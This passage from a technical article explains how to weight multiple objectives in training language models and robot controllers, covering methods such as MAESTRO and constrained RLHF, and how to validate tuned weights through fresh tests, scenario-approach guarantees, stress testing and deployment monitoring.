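| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted by gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

Halving the fixed weight on accuracy made almost no difference here either. The moving weights shortened responses by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. They also led in all three columns with a second training algorithm, but with a third, their accuracy was 1 point below that of the best fixed weights. They reached the Pareto front in about 6 fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70. With two other models, shorter responses always meant lower accuracy, and the method helped little.

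For developers who do have preferences, Lu and colleagues offer another method, which keeps the developers' weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. The results were mixed. In standard GRPO, a factor shared by all responses to a prompt should cancel out, just as totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as 0 and 1. Some of the differences in the GRPO runs may therefore be due to chance, unless the implementation departed from the standard one.

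### Which user preferences to train on

Users may want different trade-offs from the same model. Lee and colleagues train a model that takes preference weights in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." This is the language-model version of a policy that takes its weights as an input. The developer then has to decide how often each set of weights should appear in training.

Uniform sampling optimises the average across preferences, which can leave some of them poorly served. Suppose 10 percent of the sampled preferences are hard to serve. A change that gains 1 point on the other 90 percent and loses 1 point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8, so training favours it.

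Sampling the hard preferences more often would help if developers knew which ones were hard. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed sampling distributions. One favoured balanced preferences, one favoured extreme preferences, and one treated all preferences alike. The distribution favouring balanced preferences was the best of the three for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

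Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adapts the distribution during training:

1. Draw eight preferences from the current distribution and write a response under each.
2. Rank the responses on each objective, and combine the ranks using each response's own preference weights.
3. Shift the distribution towards preferences whose responses scored badly.
4. Draw 64 preferences from the new distribution, and train the model on them.

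The distribution acts as an adversary, like an optimiser that searches for the most harmful disturbance. It always covers a range of preferences, because the single worst preference could change abruptly from step to step.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with four others, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the weighted reward at the worst-served preference, averaged over five runs. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

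| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (merges one model per objective) | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups (merges models trained on mixed rewards) | at least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context (puts target scores in the prompt) | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Panacea (fixed distribution of preferences) | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
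| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

Training a separate model for each of 11 preferences took 102 hours. MAESTRO was clearly best on the first two pairs of rewards but not on the third, which trades off the quality of a summary against adding nothing to the original post. The two reward models' scores for that pair were almost independent, so there was little conflict for an adversary to exploit.

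The adversary selects preferences that give low scores rather than high regret. It may therefore concentrate on preferences that no model could satisfy well, just as a worst-case criterion concentrates on the slippery floor.

### Safety as a limit

If a model takes its reward weights from the prompt, users can set the weight on harmlessness to zero. When Lee and colleagues asked such a model which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed some at 0 percent harmless, mentioned licences and local laws at 50 percent, and refused to answer at 100 percent. A developer may not want to offer users that whole range.

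Even with fixed weights, enough helpfulness can make up for harm. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, a detailed answer to a dangerous request can earn 0.7 while a refusal earns 0.3. The constrained alternative maximises helpfulness while keeping the rate of harmful responses h below a limit d. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, is of this type. Such methods subtract λ times a measure of harm from the reward and adjust the multiplier λ as training proceeds, for example by

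λ ← max(0, λ + η(h − d))

The developer chooses the harm limit d, and training adjusts the weight λ to meet it, raising λ when responses are too harmful and lowering it when they are safer than d requires.

The limit still applies only to the training prompts. Suppose the limit d is 1 percent, 10 percent of the training prompts invite harm, and the model responds harmfully to 8 percent of those. The overall rate is 0.8 percent, which is within the limit. If 40 percent of users' prompts invite harm, the rate rises to 3.2 percent, and λ no longer adjusts because training is over.

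Another option is a gate, which gives the helpfulness reward only if the response passes a safety check. Helpfulness then can't offset harm in any single response. Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward is good evidence that gates can enforce a priority where weights fail, but it put correctness before brevity and didn't involve safety. A gate also depends on the accuracy of its safety check. If the check used the reward model that favoured refusing the yogurt question, the gate could reinforce needless refusals.

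Other recent work keeps security as one term in the weighted sum. Lu and colleagues trained a model to write database queries that return the right data and resist attacks. Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks without obeying malicious instructions. Both groups report better trade-offs than their baselines.

### New problems, languages and tools

Training on one set of problems can hurt performance on another. After Hu and colleagues trained their largest model with GRPO on problems from the LeetCode website, it solved 36 of 228 new LeetCode problems, up from 34. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the number it solved fell from 129 to 121. When they instead trained the model with their own normalisation and the same seven reward weights, it solved 55 of the LeetCode problems and still solved 129 on HumanEval. So how well a set of weights carries over to other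 problems can depend on the training algorithm.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes agents that call software tools and must fill in the tools' arguments in the user's language. Tripling the weight on the argument values raised a score for language consistency from 74.0 to 77.7 with GRPO, but cut it from 71.1 to 50.8 with PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group. Models trained with GRPO on Spanish also became more consistent in Italian, Dutch and French.

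However, averages can hide failures. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers nine models and 11 training languages. Training in one language often improved results in others, but some models got worse at difficult maths or at unfamiliar tasks with English content, even when they did as well as before in the training language.

A fixed weight can also produce a different trade-off on harder prompts. When Liu and colleagues used GDPO with a conditional length reward, 1.4 percent of responses exceeded the length limit on MATH, compared with 12.3 percent on the harder AIME problems. A developer who tested only on MATH would have underestimated the rate on AIME by a factor of almost nine.

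Lee and colleagues tested changes to both the reward models and the objectives. When new reward models rescored the existing responses on harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. They also instructed a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, through the prompt alone, to trade humour against helpfulness, and did the reverse with a second model. The responses covered four to five times as wide a range as responses from a model without this training. The models had apparently learned to follow stated weights in general, at least for objectives as familiar as these.

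Most of these tests run a trained model in new conditions without retraining it, so they can't show whether a bad result comes from a wrong weight or a poor policy.

### What developers disclose

Some developers describe how they combine rewards for the models they release. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, the developers of Kimi k1.5 add a length reward to the main reward and set its weight with an explicit parameter. The review also describes GLM-4.5V, whose training combines checkable answers with human feedback across many subjects. Its developers report that a weak reward signal for one capability can disrupt training in the others. Liu and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

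Outsiders who knew only that a developer had given length a weight of 0.5 could not work out how much accuracy the model would give up for brevity. They would also need to know how the developer normalised the rewards, whether one reward was conditional on another, and which prompts and reward models the training used.

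## Checking the weights before deployment and watching them in use

Engineers have to test whether the system works with the weights they chose, because even a full account of how they chose them doesn't show that it does. They can start with new disturbances of the kind they used for tuning, then try disturbances outside that range, and keep measuring once the system is in use.

### Fresh disturbances from the same distribution

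The first check is to freeze the weights and run the system on new disturbances drawn from the same distribution as those used in tuning. Suppose a walking robot gets through 50 new pushes without a fall. If its true fall rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent. At 95 percent confidence, its fall rate could therefore be as high as 5.8 percent. One fall in the 50 runs would raise that limit to 9.1 percent.

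Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs:

| Fall rate to rule out at 95 percent confidence | Runs needed, all without a fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If fifty prompts for a language model paraphrase the same five questions, they provide little more evidence than five prompts would.

Having no falls in the tuning runs is weaker evidence than having none in new runs, because the search picked the weights for that record. Suppose a search tests 79 candidate sets of weights, each on its own 50 pushes, and each has a true fall rate of 5 percent. Any one candidate has a 7.7 percent chance of no falls. On average, about six of the 79 will have no falls, and the chance that at least one will have none is 99.8 percent.

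Candidates are often tested on the same pushes, as they were in the search by Yeganegi and colleagues, so their results aren't independent. If the same 5 percent of possible pushes knocks over every candidate, then either all 79 survive the sample or none do, and the chance that at least one has a clean record stays at 7.7 percent. If each candidate has its own weak spot, such as pushes from the left or pushes in mid-step, that chance is close to 99.8 percent. Engineers rarely know which case they are in. The search also uses earlier scores to propose later candidates, which makes the results more dependent on one another. Testing the chosen candidate on new pushes avoids these problems, because those pushes played no part in the choice.

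A set of test pushes gives an independent check of the weights only once. If engineers adjust the weights after a failed test and test again on the same pushes, they are using those pushes for tuning. New pushes for each attempt avoid this, but the chance of passing by luck still grows with the number of attempts. A robot with a fall rate of 5 percent has a 7.7 percent chance of completing 50 runs without a fall. If ten such versions each take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 55 percent. Engineers who expect to need ten attempts can require 104 clean runs per attempt instead of 59, which keeps the overall chance of accepting such a robot below 5 percent.

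### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the bias that makes the luckiest of many equally good candidates look better than it is. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, so the result usually disappoints them. With 79 equally good candidates and independent errors, choosing the winner does no harm, but its score is on average about 2.4 standard deviations too high.

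In other cases the choice suffers too. Suppose half of all floors are easy for the speed-picking robot (k = 0.05) and half are slippery (k = 0.4), and an engineer tunes the weight on two floors picked at random:

| Floors in the sample | Chance | Weight chosen | Mean cost in the sample | True mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 25% | 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| One of each | 50% | 2.25 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
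| Both slippery | 25% | 4 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| Average | | | 2.36 | 2.69 |

No weight has a true mean cost below 2.48. The search's estimate of the lowest cost averages 2.36, but the weights it picks have a true mean cost of 2.69 on average. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call the gap between the lowest true cost and the average estimate, here 0.12, the simulation optimisation bias. They prove that, on average, the best score on a sample of simulators is at least as good as the best true score, and that this optimism does not grow as the sample gets larger.

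Their training method also estimates how much a policy could still improve. It compares the policy's score on a set of sampled simulators with the best score any policy can reach on them, and uses the difference to decide when to stop training. Policies trained this way worked without further training on two physical devices, one that balances a ball and one that balances a pendulum on a cart. The method reduces overfitting to the sampled simulators, but the proof assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the simulators.

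Engineers can also correct the winning score by pulling it towards the average of all candidates, which is the idea behind Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy. Suppose the candidates' true costs average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and one candidate has a measured cost of 10 with a standard error of 3. The corrected estimate is

20 − (20 − 10) × 4²/(4² + 3²) = 13.6

A second candidate with a measured cost of 12 and a standard error of 1 has a corrected cost of 12.5, so it is the better choice despite its higher measured cost. Unlike fresh runs, the correction requires engineers to assume how much the true costs vary, which is hard to judge when a search has concentrated on promising weights.

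### The scenario approach

Engineers can sometimes get a guarantee from the tuning runs themselves. In the scenario approach, they draw N independent samples of the disturbance, find the best design that meets its requirements on all of them, and use a theorem to limit how often that design will fail on new samples. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give this sufficient number of samples for convex problems:

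N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

- ε is the largest acceptable probability that a new disturbance breaks a requirement.
- β is the accepted risk that the N samples were so unrepresentative that the true probability exceeds ε.
- d is the number of quantities the engineers are free to choose.

With eight weights and both ε and β at 0.05, the formula gives 40 × (3.00 + 8), or 440 samples. Raising the confidence by lowering β to one in a million only about doubles the number, to 873. Lowering ε to 0.01 while keeping β at 0.05 raises it to 2,200.

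Engineers who minimise the worst cost across the samples must count that worst cost as one more variable. In an example by Campi and colleagues, a controller has two adjustable gains, which together with the worst cost make d equal to 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they needed 5,206 samples. The resulting controller kept the variance of the output at or below 1.16 for at least 99 percent of the possible systems.

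The number of variables matters because it limits how many samples can influence the result. Suppose a designer picks a single safety distance that must exceed every stopping distance in the sample. Only the longest stopping distance affects the choice. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* explains that a convex problem never has more of these decisive samples than it has variables. The other samples then act much like fresh tests that the design has passed.

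The formula also requires more samples than necessary. Campi and colleagues give an exact condition behind it, which requires 260 samples for eight variables and 59 for one. Testing a finished design also takes 59, so engineers who have already chosen their weights can get the same assurance from 59 new runs without a failure, even if their problem isn't convex.

### When the search is not convex

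A requirement is convex if, whenever two settings meet it, every mixture of the two also meets it. Requirements on trade-off weights are seldom convex. A walking robot may stay upright with two very different sets of weights and fall with the weights halfway between them. Even for the speed-picking robot, the cost is not convex in the trade-off weight w, although it is convex in speed. On the average floor, the cost curve becomes concave above w = 1.25. The figure of 440 therefore doesn't apply to most weight searches.

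Newer versions of the theory let engineers compute the guarantee after they have a design. They count k, the smallest number of samples that would have led to the same design. The failure probability ε then has an upper limit that solves

P(B = k) = β/(N·ε) · P(B > k)

where B is the number of failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present software that computes this limit for convex problems. If only 3 of 440 samples turn out to be decisive, the limit at β = 0.05 is about 2.4 percent.

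The same calculation can cover non-convex problems if the rule for choosing a design meets three conditions set out in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026). The order of the samples must not affect the design. Adding samples that the design already handles must leave it unchanged, and adding one that it fails on must change it. A search for the best average score breaks the second condition, because even a push that the robot survives alters the averages.

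A simpler search would qualify, in which engineers write a long list of candidate weights before any runs and choose the first candidate that results in no falls under any of the sampled pushes. If 3 of 50 pushes are enough to rule out all the earlier candidates on the list, the chosen candidate's fall rate is at most about 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 3 of 500 pushes are enough, the limit drops to 2.1 percent.

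Carè and colleagues extend this to properties that were not part of the search. Suppose that in 10 of those 500 runs the robot stayed upright but strayed more than half a metre from its path. Adding these 10 runs to the 3 decisive ones gives k = 13 and a limit of 5.2 percent on how often the robot strays that far. This is useful for tuning weights, because engineers often optimise a convenient substitute for the real goal and then want to know how well the system meets that goal.

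### Where the guarantee ends

All of these limits refer to new samples from the same distribution. When that distribution comes from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to simulated samples. Campi and colleagues add that the probabilities sometimes express only how important the designers consider different conditions. In that case, an ε of 1 percent doesn't mean that 1 percent of real systems will fail.

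*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain if nothing is known about how the new distribution relates to the old one. One way to measure the difference between them is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a related statistical method, that a shift of at most ρ on this measure weakens the guarantee by at most ρ.

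This helps only with small shifts. If 10 percent of floors are slippery in the simulator and 50 percent in use, the distance is 0.4, and a 5 percent limit on failures rises to 45 percent. If the robot works only on floors that the simulator never produced, the distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits failures.

### Tests outside the tuning range

Beyond that point, engineers need a different set of test conditions. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) distinguishes the distribution that planners use for ordinary scenarios from the one they need for stress tests. A stress test is meant to find where failure begins and what it looks like, not to estimate how often the system will fail.

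Engineers increase each disturbance until the system fails, then do the same with combinations of disturbances. They check how far the failure point lies beyond the range used in tuning. A robot tuned on pushes of up to 110 newtons is riskier to deploy if it first falls at 115 newtons than if it first falls at 180.

Engineers should test the weights with mechanisms that the tuning simulator lacked. A crude version of each is often enough. For example, cutting all motor torques by 20 percent can stand in for a weak battery, hot motors or worn gears. Engineers should also test with a different simulator where they can, since two simulators are less likely to leave out the same things.

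Halving and doubling each weight in turn shows whether the chosen weights work well only within a narrow range. On the simulator's average floor, halving or doubling the speed-picking robot's weight of 0.5 raises its cost by only 5 or 6 percent. On the slippery floor, doubling the weight cuts the cost from 5 to 3.78, while halving it raises the cost to 7.14. Only the test on the slippery floor shows which way the weight should move. A policy trained with fixed weights needs retraining for each change.

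**The report should give the result for each objective separately.** Suppose hospital staff consider one newton of bump force as bad as 10 seconds of delivery time. A delivery robot that takes 80 seconds and bumps with 5 newtons has a total of 130, and so does one that takes 50 seconds and bumps with 8 newtons. If a robot changed from the first behavior to the second in a new building, the weighted total would stay the same. An average can also hide a few violent bumps, so the report should include the worst runs as well.

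Engineers still need to run these tests after training on a wide range of conditions. To compare training ranges, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* tested every algorithm and training range on the same 30 sampled environments, 15 close to the normal settings and 15 shifted. Body masses in the shifted set were 15 to 30 percent above or below normal. The narrowest training range varied masses by at most 15 percent, so it excluded the shifted environments, but the two widest ranges included them.

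Including the test conditions in training did not reliably improve results on them. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, the narrowest training range worked well even though it included none of the shifted environments. So whether a condition lies inside the training range is a poor guide to whether the system can handle it. The comparison was run in simulation, and its results are for the best training run of each kind, so a typical run may do worse. It also tested policies rather than trade-off weights, though weights affect performance only through the policies they produce.

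### Finding the combinations that fail

Tests that change one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two change together. Engineers can search for these combinations using scenario discovery. They run the finished system under thousands of sampled conditions, mark each run as a success or a failure on each objective, and look for simple ranges of conditions that contain most of the failures and few successes. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.

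The speed-picking robot with a weight of 0.5 drives at v = 1, and its cost per crossing is 1 + 10m + 10k, where m is the rate at which people bump into a slow robot. In this example, k ranges from 0.05 to 0.45, m ranges from 0 to 0.4, and the owners regard any cost above 5.5 as a failure. Engineers will find no failures if they vary only k, with m at its usual value of 0, or only m, with k at 0.05, even though half of all the combinations of k and m fail.

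Two candidate descriptions of the failures are:

| Conditions | Share of all failures that they include | Share of their runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| k above 0.25 and m above 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| k above 0.15 and m above 0.1 | 88% | 78% |

The stricter description is a reliable warning but misses half the failures. The looser one catches most of them but would also trigger when the robot is doing fine. Neither is exact, because the true boundary is a diagonal line. Half the combinations fail, but that share depends on the ranges the engineers chose, so it doesn't mean half of all real crossings will fail. People who know the building have to judge how often it is both slippery and crowded.

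Engineers should also calculate the best possible result in each scenario, as Shavazipour and colleagues did for the lake problem, to find out which failures another weight would prevent. At k = 0.45 and m = 0.05, the robot's cost is 6, and a better weight would lower it to 4.1. At k = 0.45 and m = 0.4, the cost is 9.5, and no speed brings it below 9.1. New weights would fix the first case, but in the second the owners need a different robot, fewer people on the floor, or a higher limit.

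### What to monitor

Scenario discovery also shows which conditions to watch in use. For this robot, the floor's slipperiness and the number of people matter most in combination, so an alarm on either one alone would go off too late or too often. Engineers should also monitor each objective, unweighted and in its own unit, because results can get worse while conditions look normal.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how a change in the mix of queries can lower the precision of systems that answer only some queries in order to reach a certified precision. When questions outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent of queries, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 75.3 percent. Correcting for the new mix, when it was known exactly, restored precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of queries.

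Shifts are worse when the queries look the same but the right answers have changed, because input monitoring can't detect them. For a robot, the equivalent would be a floor that looks the same to its camera after a change of wax. Even monitoring that checked outcomes was slow, detecting only 11.3 percent of a 2.5 percent shift of this kind within 2,000 checks.

Small changes in a failure rate are hard to catch. Suppose a robot normally fails on 1 percent of trips, and an alarm goes off if the robot fails 12 or more times in a batch of 500 trips. At the normal failure rate, about one batch in 200 triggers a false alarm. If the rate doubles, the chance that a batch triggers the alarm is only about 30 percent. If the rate quadruples, the chance is about 98 percent. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms.

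Continuous measurements give earlier warning than counts of rare failures. If a robot's average foot slip increases by half a standard deviation, about 44 trips are enough to detect it with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of a miss. Near-collisions, hard braking and battery voltage can also give early warning if stress tests have shown that they change before the system fails.

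### Deciding in advance what triggers a response

Engineers should set the alarm levels and the responses before deployment. Once a system is at work, its owners have reasons to explain away a bad week, and someone who looks through the records before choosing a threshold can easily find one that the system has just avoided crossing. For a delivery robot, the plan might look like this:

| What the monitor shows | Response |
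|---|---|
| Bumps get harder, but floor, load and crowding are within the tested ranges | Keep working within set limits, find out whether the weights or the policy are at fault, and retune if it is the weights |
| Friction or battery voltage leaves the tested range | Switch to a fallback that engineers have tested in those conditions |
| Failures rise after a change that should have reduced them | Stop automatic adjustment and switch to the fallback |
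| Staff or patients put a different value on quiet or speed | Ask them for new preference weights, then retune |
| Someone is injured, or the fallback breaks a hard limit | Withdraw the robot |

Retuned weights go through the whole process again, starting with the first test. Data from the failure can be used to search for new weights but not to test them, and the test must also cover the original conditions. Each round of retuning is another chance to pass by luck, so after several rounds a test with no failures is weaker evidence unless it includes more runs than before.

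### Acceptance checklist

Before a set of weights goes into use, its engineers should have done the following:

1. Frozen the weights, the policy and the definition of failure.
2. Tested on fresh, independent disturbances, with at least 299 clean runs for a claim of less than 1 percent failures, and recorded every earlier attempt.
3. Stated which distribution any guarantee refers to, along with its ε and β.
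4. Increased the disturbances, singly and together, until the system failed.
5. Tested at least one mechanism that was absent during tuning.
6. Halved and doubled each weight, in both normal and stressful conditions.
7. Reported every objective in its own unit, with the worst runs as well as the average.
8. Identified the combinations of conditions that cause failure, and which of them new weights could fix.
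9. Set alarm levels for objectives and conditions, tested the fallback, and named the person who can withdraw the system.
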